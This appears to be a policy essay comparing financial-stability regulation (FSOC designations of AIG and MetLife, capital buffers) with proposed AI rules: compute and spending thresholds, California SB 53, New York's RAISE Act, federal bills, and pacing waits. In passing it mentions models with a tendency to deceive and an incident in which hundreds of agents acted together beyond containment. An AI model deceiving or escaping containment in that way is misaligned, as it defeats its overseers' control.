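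Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a law requiring developers to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. The wait would start at 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic will begin with a voluntary 14-day wait. Parekh's *AI* (2026) reports that safety work is exempt from the wait and that Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

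The AI Futures Project, a research group that favours a much longer slowdown, has estimated what several of these measures would achieve:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
| --- | --- |
| 60–90 day wait | About 2 months |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks |
| Six-week delay in training one model | 2–3 days |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | About a year |

The first three estimates come from Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, and the estimate for the cap comes from Larsen and Dean (2026), *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. The four figures are not strictly comparable because they refer to different events. Those for the two waits refer to the full automation of AI research, the one for the training delay to the arrival of dangerous capabilities, and the one for the cap to an "intelligence explosion". All of them depend on a speculative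 model of how AI speeds up its own development, and Lifland stresses that his have wide uncertainty. They are more useful for ranking the measures than for predicting dates.

Unlike Mehta's index, a waiting period has a fixed length, but it still restricts developers more during a boom, without anyone having to measure the boom. If a developer finishes a new model every 180 days, a 60-day wait leaves it 120 days to use each one for research before the next is finished. If it finishes one every 60 days, each model is out of date by the time the wait ends.

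Someone has to decide which models are "significantly" more capable. A developer could make four improvements of 5% each and claim that none was significant, though together they compound to 22%. Lifland's estimate for the 60–90 day wait rests on the generous assumption that the rule covers every small improvement. A regulator could close this gap by comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait.

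### Capability does not fall back

When a credit boom ends, often badly, releasing the buffer helps banks keep lending. But existing AI models stay as capable as before if progress slows, so relaxing the rules at that point could leave the same dangerous models with fewer controls.

Mehta's case for relaxing requirements is partly political, since he thinks rules that loosen in calm periods are more likely to survive changes of government than rules that only tighten. A better argument, based on safety, is that a pause in progress gives evaluators time to catch up. But then the requirements should depend on the testing backlog rather than the speed of progress.

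Suppose evaluators can examine one major model a month, and developers finish three a month for four months. Eight models are then waiting to be examined. If developers slow to one model every two months, the backlog takes another 16 months to clear. A rule based on the speed of development would relax at the start of those 16 months, when eight of the twelve models were still unexamined.

### Weeks instead of years

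A one-year delay is short compared with a financial cycle of 15 to 20 years, but in AI it could make a rule useless. If the computing power behind the best models doubled every six months, it would quadruple in the year that a bank buffer takes to come into force. It would grow eightfold in the 18 months before most of the SAFE AI Act took effect, though the bill's emergency powers to halt a model would start almost immediately.

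Mehta would shorten the period over which officials measure progress to between a few weeks and a few quarters. Faster measurement helps only if the response is equally fast, and for many controls it can be. Banks get a year because they have to earn or raise the extra capital, and with less time they would cut lending. But a developer can disconnect an agent from a network in minutes. Independent testing takes longer, so a regulator could restrict the agent first and lift the restrictions once it passes.

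For AI, it makes sense to tighten requirements quickly and relax them slowly, whereas banking authorities raise the capital buffer slowly and release it at once.

### Hiding progress

A rule triggered by progress gives developers a reason to hide that progress, or to rush past a threshold before the rule takes effect. Banks have less scope to hide their lending, because every loan also appears in the borrower's accounts, whereas a developer can keep a model inside the company, where no customer will see it.

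Mehta suggests gradual increases in requirements, a role for developers in setting the thresholds, audits, and penalties for false reports. Because he uses a total for all developers, each developer would also gain somewhat less by hiding its progress than under a rule based on its own score. If five developers have equal ECAR and one developer's rises by 50%, the total rises by only 10%. But that developer would also gain little by slowing down, and its four competitors would face stricter rules because of its growth.

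Inspectors inside the company would be a more direct answer. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls embedded outside evaluators the key step in verifying any commitment on pace, and cites the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. Larsen and Dean propose that auditors check how each developer divides its computing power among research, safety and customers. Computing power is easier to measure than capability, but measuring it would not reveal a discovery that made the same chips far more productive.

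Even an honest developer could avoid a trigger by not running the test that would set it off. Regulators could require tests on a fixed schedule, including for models used only inside the company, and treat a missing result as if the model had crossed the threshold.

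## Firms or activities in finance, from AIG and MetLife to 2026

Regulators who impose an extra requirement, such as a capital surcharge, a stress test or a countercyclical buffer, must decide who has to meet it. Entity-based regulation applies it to firms with certain characteristics, such as their size or links to other firms, while activity-based regulation applies it to anyone who carries out a given activity. Lawmakers now face this choice over AI, but American financial regulators have argued about it since 2008, when the insurer AIG received the largest rescue of any single company.

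### AIG in 2008

American International Group (AIG) had about $1 trillion of assets and a credit rating in the AA range in the summer of 2008. Much of its trouble that year came from AIG Financial Products, a unit of a few hundred people that sold credit default swaps. The seller of such a swap collects a regular fee and promises to cover the buyer's losses if a bond defaults. AIG had sold this protection on roughly $80 billion of securities backed largely by American mortgages.

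These contracts could drain AIG's cash before anybody defaulted. If the market price of $100 of insured securities fell to $80, the contract's buyer could typically demand collateral for most of the $20 difference, and more if rating agencies downgraded AIG. AIG's life insurers had also lent out bonds in exchange for cash and put much of it into mortgage securities. As the crisis deepened, the borrowers returned the bonds and wanted their cash back.

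No regulator supervised both businesses effectively. State insurance departments supervised the life insurers. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal regulator of savings banks, supervised the parent company because AIG owned a small savings bank. The office's authority extended to Financial Products, but its expertise was in mortgages and deposits, not derivatives.

Rating agencies downgraded AIG on September 15, 2008, the day Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy. The next day, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion, and the government took a stake of almost 80% in the company. Public commitments eventually reached about $182 billion. The government had recovered its money by the end of 2012, with a gain of about $23 billion, but it had taken an enormous risk.

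### Two grounds for designation

Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a committee of financial regulators chaired by the Treasury secretary. The council may designate a nonbank financial company, which then comes under the Federal Reserve's supervision and stricter rules on matters such as capital, access to cash and concentration. Two-thirds of the voting members, including the chair, must approve a designation. At least 85% of the company's revenue or assets must be financial, so a technology company that merely supplies banks would not qualify.

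The council can use either of two grounds:

- **Distress.** Serious financial trouble at the company could threaten the country's financial stability.
- **Activities.** The nature, scope, size, scale, concentration, interconnectedness or mix of what the company does could pose the same threat.

The second ground does not require the company to be in trouble, so a solvent company whose trading could disrupt an important market might qualify. Despite the ground's wording, this is entity-based regulation, because the stricter rules apply only to the designated company and not to others that do the same things.

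The council judges nonbanks case by case, without a formula like the one that gives each big bank a score and a surcharge. It has designated only four nonbanks under this power.

| Company | Designated | Designation ended | How it ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIG | July 2013 | September 2017 | The council rescinded it |
| GE Capital | July 2013 | June 2016 | The council rescinded it after the company shrank |
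| Prudential Financial | September 2013 | October 2018 | The council rescinded it |
| MetLife | December 2014 | March 2016 | A court rescinded it |

GE Capital was the lending arm of the manufacturer General Electric and relied heavily on short-term debt. In 2015, General Electric announced that it would sell most of the business and seek to end the designation. By the time the council ended the designation, GE Capital's assets had fallen to less than half their 2012 level, and it had much less short-term debt.

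This is the best evidence that designation can change a company's behaviour. It isn't conclusive, since General Electric also wanted to return to manufacturing, which its shareholders valued more. The loans moved to other firms. Wells Fargo, already a G-SIB, bought a large part of them, and the investment firm Blackstone bought much of the property business.

AIG had also roughly halved in size since the crisis. Prudential, however, was larger in 2018 than when the council designated it, so its release reflected a change in the council's judgement more than a reduction in the company's size.

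### What the council said about MetLife

In July 2013, the council told MetLife, the largest American life insurer, that it was under detailed review. Over the next 17 months, the company met council staff twelve times and submitted more than 21,000 pages. The council then voted 9–1 to designate it, and MetLife sued.

The council had used only the first ground, distress. It gave four main reasons. Companies that MetLife owed money to could suffer large losses if it got into trouble. MetLife might also have to sell assets quickly, which would disrupt markets. Existing regulators could not prevent either kind of damage. Finally, MetLife was so complex that winding it up would take a long time, prolonging the uncertainty.

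Regulators had worried about these channels since 2008. But the council had not estimated how likely MetLife was to fail, how much its creditors would lose, or what designation would cost. In *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, Collyer (2016) found that these omissions made the decision "arbitrary and capricious", the legal standard for overturning it.

### The court's three objections

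The first objection was that the council had not assessed how vulnerable MetLife was to distress. The council's 2012 guidance had sorted its evidence into six categories. Size, substitutability and interconnectedness were for assessing how much damage a company's distress could do. Leverage, reliance on short-term funding and existing supervision were for assessing how vulnerable the company was to distress. For MetLife, the council assumed distress and used all six categories to assess the damage it could do.

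The council argued that it had never promised to estimate the likelihood of distress, and that such a test would be "falsely precise". Judge Collyer replied that the council's guidance described highly leveraged companies as "more likely to be more vulnerable". An agency may change its policy if it admits the change and explains it, but the council's lawyers insisted that the policy had not changed.

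Collyer's second objection was that the council had assumed the losses it needed to demonstrate. The council's guidance defined a threat to financial stability as an impairment severe enough to do "significant damage" to the broader economy. For example, the council pointed to $30.6 billion of MetLife-backed securities whose holders "could sustain losses", but did not project how large those losses would be or which holders would then have to sell other assets.

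The council also refused to deduct $48.7 billion of collateral from its total for what others could lose. Suppose MetLife owes a lender $100, and the lender holds $90 of bonds as collateral. If MetLife fails and the bonds keep their value, the lender loses $10. The council argued that counting only the $10 would be misleading, because the lender might sell the bonds and push down their price for everyone. That is a real danger, as in the earlier example of the ten banks, but the damage would come from the sale of $90 of bonds rather than a $100 loss on the loan, and the council estimated neither effect.

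Collyer remarked that the council's focus on interconnectedness would have suited the second ground, under which a company's activities alone can justify designation. But the council had not invoked it.

The third objection was that the council had not considered the cost to MetLife. Collyer relied on *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), in which the Supreme Court faulted the Environmental Protection Agency for deciding to regulate power plants without considering costs, which the agency itself put at $9.6 billion a year. The council argued that Dodd-Frank required it to consider "risk-related" factors, and that the cost to a company was not one. Collyer disagreed, partly because MetLife had argued that billions of dollars in new costs could weaken the company.

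The most debatable part of the MetLife ruling is its requirement that the council consider the cost of designation. Congress listed ten specific factors for the council to consider, and cost is not among them. The cost was also hard to know because the Federal Reserve had not yet written the stricter rules for designated insurers, though the council was willing to count the benefits of those unwritten rules.

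The council could have answered the first two objections by openly changing its guidance and estimating some losses, or it could have started again on the second ground. Collyer did not find that MetLife was safe, and she accepted that the company was eligible for designation even though more than 30% of its assets were abroad.

The government appealed, as it had promised to do (Insurance Journal, *Judge Calls FSOC Review of MetLife ‘Fatally Flawed;’ Government Vows Appeal*, 2016). The Trump administration took office before the appeals court ruled. In January 2018 the two sides dropped the case, so no higher court has settled whether the council must weigh costs.

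### The guidance of 2019, 2023 and 2026

Since then, the council has changed its approach with each new administration. In 2019, under Trump, it adopted requirements close to what MetLife had wanted. It dropped them in 2023, under Biden, and in March 2026 it proposed to restore most of them. The proposal in the Federal Register (2026) compares the three versions.

| | 2019 | 2023 | 2026 proposal |
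| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Order of approach | Activities first, designation only if that is not enough | No fixed order | Activities first, as in 2019 |
| Cost-benefit analysis | Required, and benefits must justify costs | Not required | Required, as in 2019 |
| Likelihood of distress | Assessed for designations on the distress ground | Not assessed | Assessed, as in 2019 |
| Damage that counts as a threat | "Severe" damage to the economy | Substantial impairment of the financial system's ability to support the economy | "Severe" damage to the economy |

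The council dropped the fixed order in 2023 because it wanted to be able to respond to a threat whatever its source. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2023) thought the changes could make new designations easier. Another law firm, Debevoise, expects the latest proposal to "lengthen and narrow the path to designation" (*Back to the Future*, 2026).

Under the 2026 proposal, the council would first look for risky products or practices across the whole market and ask existing regulators to deal with them. It could send an agency a written warning and request a written reply by a deadline. If it then considered designating a company, it would tell the company or its regulators how to avoid designation. It would also treat rules that hold back economic growth as a possible risk to financial stability.

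The likelihood of distress largely determines the result of the cost-benefit analysis. Suppose a company's failure would cost the economy $500 billion, and designation would halve its chance of failing at a cost of $1 billion a year. If the chance without designation is 1% a year, designation saves an average of $2.5 billion a year and is worth the cost. If the chance is 0.1%, it saves an average of only $250 million a year, which is less than it costs.

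A company's survival so far is weak evidence of whether its chance of failing each year is 1% or 0.1%, because it would have an 82% chance of surviving 20 years in the first case and a 98% chance in the second. The council would also look at measures such as "distance to default", which uses a company's share price and debts to estimate how close it is to failure. But Crockett and Borio had warned that market measures look best near the peak of a boom, and AIG's credit rating was still high a few months before its rescue.

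The proposal partly answers this in two ways. The council would estimate the likelihood of distress assuming that the economy and the financial industry were already under stress, which is more sensible than assuming good times. It also would not have to show that distress was reasonably likely. Still, a company fighting designation could challenge every estimate in court.

The council voted unanimously to publish the proposal, according to the Investment Company Institute's *FSOC Moves Toward More Tailored Systemic Risk Framework* (2026). The institute, which represents investment funds, welcomed the proposal and urged the Senate to pass a related bill, the FSOC Improvement Act. In Public Citizen's *Comment to FSOC*, three advocacy groups opposed it because it would make risky companies harder to designate.

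The council does not seem to have finalized the proposal by early December 2026. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) of the July 15 meeting reports that members discussed the public comments and would keep working on a final version. *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), an account of the September 29 meeting, mentions no action on the proposal. The 2023 guidance remains in force until the council adopts a replacement.

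The different versions have mattered less in practice than one would expect from the argument over them. The council's designation committee is supposed to meet every quarter. The government inspectors' *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (CIGFO, 2026) found that it did not meet once between December 2019 and July 2024, because the council had selected no company for review. That period includes the first eight months of the 2023 rules, which made designation easier.

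### The case for regulating activities

Designation subjects competitors to different rules. Suppose two insurers sell the same annuity, a product that pays a regular income, and the council designates only the larger one. If stricter rules add $20 to its cost per customer, some customers will move to the smaller insurer, which can sell the annuity without the extra protection. The CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) describes this worry about competitors that escape the costs of designation. A rule for the annuity itself would apply to both insurers.

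Designation might also lead lenders to believe that the government will rescue the company. Lenders who believe this will charge it less interest and worry less about its risks, which gives it an advantage over its competitors and a reason to borrow more.

The behaviour of the designated companies casts doubt on this second argument. If cheaper funding had outweighed the burden of regulation, MetLife would have had little reason to spend years fighting the label, and General Electric would not have sought to end it. Lenders may still expect a rescue, but they can expect one for any very large company, even one without the label, such as AIG in 2008.

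Activity-based rules are most useful when a risk is spread over many firms. The market can probably cope if one fund sells $2 billion of corporate bonds in a panic, but a hundred funds doing so on the same day would sell $200 billion, even though none is large enough to designate. European insurers did something similar in 2002, when they all sold shares. Limiting how quickly investors can withdraw from any such fund would reduce the danger, while designating the largest fund would barely affect it.

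### The case for regulating firms

Kress, McCoy and Schwarcz make the main academic defence of designation in *Regulating Entities and Activities* (2019). They argue that the danger a firm poses depends on how its activities and risk management interact, so a regulator who considers each activity separately can miss it.

Suppose a firm has $15 billion in cash and two businesses. In a crisis, each business could need $10 billion, the first to meet calls for collateral and the second to repay lenders. A regulator who looked at only one business would find more than enough cash. But if the same fall in house prices hits both in the same week, the firm needs $20 billion and runs out. Two separate firms, each with one of the businesses and $15 billion in cash, would survive.

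AIG's credit default swaps and its bond lending both depended on mortgage securities, and AIG needed cash for both when those securities lost value. A rule for swaps would have made AIG safer, but only someone who looked at the whole company could have added up the two cash needs.

AIG is an awkward example for this argument, though, because the Office of Thrift Supervision already had authority over the parent company. Its failure shows that a single supervisor is not enough if it lacks the skill or the will to use its powers. The Federal Reserve would be an improvement because it would bring more expertise to a designated company and a duty to consider the effects on the rest of the system. The company could still fail, as did large banks that the Federal Reserve supervised before 2008.

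Kress and his co-authors also argue that no US agency can regulate an activity wherever it occurs. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates investment funds, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission regulates many derivatives, and the states regulate insurance. The council can recommend a rule to these agencies but cannot make them adopt it. The council's proposed system of written warnings and replies would put more pressure on them, but they could still refuse.

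By 2019, the council had formally recommended such a rule only once, and the result was disappointing. Money market funds invest in short-term debt and let investors withdraw at any time, so they are prone to runs, as banks without deposit insurance are. In 2012, the council proposed to the SEC three reforms of these funds. The SEC adopted its own, weaker version, as Kress and colleagues recount. Investors fled from some of these funds again in March 2020, and the Federal Reserve had to support them, as it had in 2008.

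Activity-based rules may still work. The SEC had the authority to adopt a stronger rule and chose not to. Kress, McCoy and Schwarcz think such rules are better than designation at dealing with risks that are correlated across firms, and they want both. But they argue that activity-based rules would need a single financial stability regulator with the power to write them.

Requiring the council to try regulating activities first will delay the designation of firms, because the agencies may take months to reply or may do too little. The review of MetLife alone took 17 months under the simpler 2012 procedure, much longer than AIG took to go from a high credit rating to a rescue.

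International regulators have nevertheless moved in the same direction as the council. The Financial Stability Board began publishing a list of systemically important insurers in 2013 but stopped updating it in 2017 while regulators worked on an activity-based alternative.

### When risk moves to less regulated firms

Both approaches must deal with business that moves to escape the rules. Suppose a lender's owners want a return of 12% and its debt costs 4%. A bank that must fund 10% of a loan with capital pays 0.1 × 12% + 0.9 × 4% = 4.8% for its funding. A nonbank that uses only 5% capital pays 4.4%, so it can undercut the bank by $400,000 a year on a $100 million loan. The nonbank's investors would probably demand a higher return because it has less capital to absorb losses, which would narrow the gap.

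A borrower is no less likely to default on a loan from a nonbank than on the same loan from a bank, and banks may still be exposed. A private credit fund, which lends investors' money directly to companies, often also borrows from a bank. If the fund makes $100 million of loans with $40 million from investors and $60 million from a bank, the investors absorb the first $40 million of losses. This gives the bank substantial protection, but the bank relies on the fund to value the loans.

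In *Even the Federal Reserve has trouble seeing into the nonbank black box*, Vigna (2026) points out that the Federal Reserve has limited information about nonbanks and private credit, while banks are lending more and more to both.

Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr rejects the idea of relaxing bank rules to keep lending where supervisors can see it. He argues that strong bank regulation reduces the risks from nonbanks, and warns that lower capital requirements and lighter supervision could create a credit "sugar high" (Campbell 2026, *Fed's Barr*). His position makes sense if banks finance the nonbanks, because a well-capitalised bank can survive a fund's default without cutting its other lending.

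The other response is to extend regulation to the firms that receive the business. Designation suits a case like AIG, where one company has accumulated a large share of a risk. It works poorly for hundreds of private credit funds, because the council would have to justify each designation separately and investors could move their money to an undesignated fund. A common limit on borrowing or a duty to report loans would work better for these funds, if a regulator had the power to impose it on all of them.

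## Developers, models or uses as the target of AI rules

AI rules can target firms or activities, as financial rules can, but they can also target models. An entity-based rule covers large developers. An activity-based rule, which AI lawyers usually call use-based, covers particular uses, such as screening job applicants or reading medical scans. A model-based rule covers models based on their properties, most often the amount of computing power ("compute") used to train them.

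### One case under three rules

Suppose a developer spends $5 billion a year on AI research. It uses 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a small model that no customer ever uses. It runs 400 copies of the model inside the company to write and test code for its next large model.

A model-based rule with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations does not cover the small model, because training it took only a fifth of that. The threshold applies only to training compute, so the number of copies makes no difference. If each of the 400 copies uses 2 × 10²⁰ operations a day, running them all for 250 days takes as much compute as the training did.

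A use-based rule for hiring, lending and medicine does not cover copies of an AI model that do AI research either. Lawmakers could add automated AI research to the list of uses, but the rule would then also cover a university group running three copies, unless it exempted small users.

An entity-based rule covers the developer because of its spending. The rule's duties extend to the 400 copies if the developer has to assess the risks of everything it runs internally, but not if it only has to assess its largest models.

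### The argument for covering developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make the main case for an entity-based approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. They would keep some rules for models and uses, but a developer's own characteristics would determine whether the regime covers it.

They argue that training compute is a poor proxy for danger. Supporters of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, chose a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to capture the generation of models after GPT-4. No research had shown that models become dangerous at that point. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons before it answers and performs better when given more time to do so. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many of the largest models at mathematics and coding, though its training compute was almost certainly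 below the threshold.

Compute is also getting harder to count. Developers once used about 99% of it to teach a model to predict text, but by mid-2025 observers thought that later stages of training took 10–20%. Some of those stages use data generated by other models. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations on its main training run, 2 × 10²⁵ on generating practice problems, and 2 × 10²⁵ on a run that crashed. The model is over the threshold if everything counts, but under it if only the main run does. Two states with the same threshold could therefore disagree about whether the model exceeds it if they count different operations.

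A law could instead refer directly to dangerous properties, such as a tendency to deceive. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that developers would then have a reason not to look for these properties. Researchers also disagree about how to measure them.

Some risks come from a developer's conduct rather than from any property of a model. A developer might let a foreign government steal an important algorithm, hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish the committee that oversees safety. Risks can also come from a combination of models, even if each could pass a separate test. For example, one model may be a highly capable agent that lacks knowledge of dangerous biology, while another has that knowledge but can do little by itself. Similarly, a firm's two businesses may each have enough cash when considered separately, but not if both need it in the same week.

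Ball and Ramakrishnan liken AI developers to banks rather than drug makers. A drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does later, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. But a failure in a bank's processes can quickly make a safe product risky. Widely used AI models are more like bank products because attackers keep finding new ways to misuse them and developers keep changing them. If a developer updates a model every week, a model-based rule has to specify which of the 13 versions in a quarter count as new models. An entity-based rule can instead require a quarterly report on any dangerous capabilities the developer has found.

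This comparison supports supervising whole companies, but a supervisor who examines them one by one could miss a flaw that all their models share.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion in the previous calendar year on research to build broadly capable AI, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. The figure is only an illustration. Because planned spending counts, a company that spent $300 million last year and has budgeted $2 billion for this year is covered immediately. They estimate that five to ten American firms are building frontier systems.

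### The case for model-based and use-based rules

Supporters of model-based rules think a developer's duties should depend on how dangerous its model is. If a company with a budget of $50 million trains a model that can help someone make a pathogen, the public needs as much protection from that model as from a larger company's. Such rules also place the burden on developers and leave their customers free to use AI as they like. And a developer can estimate a model's training compute before training begins, so it knows early which rules will apply.

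A fixed compute threshold covers more companies over time. If the price of compute halves every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost $25 million in four years. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that the investor David Sacks made a similar complaint about a draft bill with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Lawmakers could raise the threshold regularly, but a model that can help with an attack is still dangerous when newer models are larger.

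The usual argument for use-based rules is that they leave developers free to experiment. These rules can also account for context, since the same model may be harmless when it drafts letters but dangerous when it orders a hospital's drugs.

Use-based rules also have an advantage for macroprudential purposes, because a regulator has to regulate hospitals if it wants them to keep a tested fallback or report which models they depend on. According to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026), draft federal legislation from June 2026 left most businesses that use AI outside its direct scope. Such a law could make each developer more careful without reducing the number of hospitals that rely on the same developer.

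Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that use-based rules can be the most burdensome. They cite HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required businesses using AI in decisions about jobs, loans or healthcare to complete impact assessments. The bill defined these decisions so broadly that a company posting a job advertisement on social media might have needed an assessment, because an algorithm chooses who sees the post. They also argue that users can do little about dangers that arise during training, such as a model's tendency to deceive.

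The second criticism of regulating uses is stronger than the first, which applies mainly to badly drafted rules. For example, a rule requiring hospitals to test a backup method for reading scans would apply to a limited set of institutions and would not need to define a "decision". But no hospital could be expected to find a hidden flaw that the model's developer had missed.

I think AI needs both developer rules and use-based rules, much as Kress and colleagues argued that finance needs both entity-based and activity-based rules. Developer rules suit risks that arise inside the company, while use-based rules suit risks that arise when many users depend on the same model.

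### Objections to a spending trigger

A newcomer could build a dangerous model cheaply. If the cost of reaching a given level of capability halves every year, matching a model that costs $1 billion today will cost $125 million in three years, far below the sample trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that an entity-based regime would not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread this widely. They think it would still be necessary, because the most advanced developers would pose additional risks, but they admit they have no very good answer for everyone else. They mainly suggest investing heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

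One partial remedy is to cover any developer whose spending passes a threshold or whose models show dangerous capabilities in a test. The test would give small developers a reason not to look for such capabilities, which is the problem Ball and Ramakrishnan worry about, so someone other than the developer would have to run it.

A rule triggered by a developer's spending can require the original developer of an open-weight model to test it before release. After release, anyone can download the model, and the developer cannot monitor its use or withdraw it. Someone with $10,000 may be able to remove its safeguards. A compute threshold could still classify the modified model as dangerous, but a regulator would struggle to find everyone running it. Rules for users and for companies that host models would reach some of them, though probably not a determined criminal. The most useful checks on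 open-weight models are therefore those made before release.

A company might also split itself up to stay below the threshold. A developer that spends $1.5 billion could divide its research among three subsidiaries that each spend $500 million. Banking law deals with this by treating companies under common control as one, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such evasion to be obvious in an industry with so few large developers.

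### What California and New York chose

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, combines a model trigger with an entity trigger. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

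All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents and publish basic information about each new frontier model they release. Large developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise their risk assessments, and send the state a summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months.

New York first chose a different trigger. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute to train frontier models. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, it also covered models that cost more than $5 million in compute to make by distillation, which means using a large model to train another, usually smaller one. The governor signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and the amended law takes effect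 on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now has the same two thresholds as SB 53 and no distillation clause.

| | California | New York |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | The same |
| Large developer | Revenue above $500 million | The same |
| Normal deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
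| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, then $3 million |

New York has given its financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services, the job of overseeing large frontier AI developers. A large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the oversight office's costs. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the department also has broad power to write rules.

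Neither law does much about the 400 copies. The developer has presumably trained larger models too, so it counts as a large frontier developer if its revenue is high enough. But its duties apply to its frontier models, and the small model is not one. The developer can leave the copies out of its quarterly summary, and SB 53 only encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models. New York's original distillation clause might have covered the small model if the developer had distilled it from a frontier model.

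SB 53 selects companies partly by size but still regulates them model by model. Lawmakers could close this gap by requiring large developers to assess the internal use of all their AI systems that can act without human approval. Limiting the duty to these systems would exempt tools such as spam filters.

Revenue is also a worse measure than spending. A lab could raise $5 billion from investors, spend $2 billion on training and have nothing to sell. It would avoid the stricter duties in both states unless it had an affiliate with large revenues. New York's original trigger, which was based on spending, would have covered it.

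The thresholds in California's SB 53 may change. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend any updates by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will cover them and whether outsiders can verify this. California was still implementing the law in November 2026, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes.

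The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The small model exceeds that threshold, but Mehta points out that the Act largely doesn't cover purely internal tools.

### Federal bills in December 2026

Congress has not passed a frontier AI law, but its drafts have moved towards covering developers by spending. The June draft applied only to developers with revenues above $50 million, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, dropped that minimum. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, explains that basic duties would begin as soon as a developer crossed the compute threshold. A test based on AI development spending would also cover labs with plenty of capital but no revenue. The top tier, with financial thresholds of $5 billion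 and $10 billion, would cover roughly five companies, which would have to retain a licensed outside body to assess them continuously.

The regulator could raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending by rule, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). That would keep startups outside the rules as compute gets cheaper. But covering small models that become dangerous would require lower thresholds or a different test.

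By December 4, Trahan had revised the bill and two stronger proposals had appeared. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. Hashim and colleagues report that the MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, so it would not affect a model that is never released. The draft SAFE AI Act comes closest to dealing with the 400 copies, because government evaluators inside the company would test models before internal use as well as before release. They would test this model only if the final text covers it.

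*Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add this language after the Hugging Face hack, in which hundreds of agents acted together. A containment duty would suit an entity-based law because it concerns how a company runs its agents, whatever their size.

The Trump administration has a "voluntary framework" for developers of "covered frontier models" but reportedly declined to publish the final version, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Without a published definition, outsiders cannot check whether the framework covers a given model.

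### What a court could ask

Numerical triggers largely avoid the problem that led the Financial Stability Oversight Council to lose the MetLife case. If a law covers every developer with more than $500 million in revenue, no agency has to justify choosing a particular one. An agency would have to do so if it designated developers case by case, as it would under Mehta's proposed tier. The council could not make these designations because AI developers do not earn enough of their revenue from finance, so Congress would have to give the power to another agency.

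A designated developer could sue and ask three questions based on the MetLife ruling:

- **Did the agency follow its own method?** If its guidance promises to consider how likely harm is, it cannot simply assume that the harm occurs.
- **How large would the damage be after existing protections?** In the earlier hospital example, model A reads 60,000 scans a day and doctors can take over 30,000 of them. An agency that counted all 60,000 as lost would repeat the council's mistake of ignoring the collateral that MetLife's lenders held.
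- **What would designation cost?** The developer could point to the expense of audits and to revenue lost while it waits for approval.

There is little evidence on how likely a disaster is, and a clean record is as weak a guide for an AI developer as for a financial company. If five developers had each operated for four years without a disaster, the yearly chance of one could still be as high as 14% per developer, because even at that rate all five would avoid disaster for four years about 5% of the time. Models also change so quickly that the early years may be of little use in predicting later ones.

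This uncertainty matters for a cost-benefit test. If a disaster would cost $100 billion, and designation would prevent a quarter of disasters at a cost of $200 million a year, designation is worthwhile only if the chance of a disaster exceeds 0.8% a year. Neither an agency nor a developer could show from the record above whether it does.

The evidence on costs is somewhat better for light rules. According to SB 53, the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so legally requiring them to do so probably adds only a modest cost. Mandatory delays could cost far more. If a new model would add $4 billion a year to a developer's revenue, a 90-day delay would cost it about $1 billion in sales.

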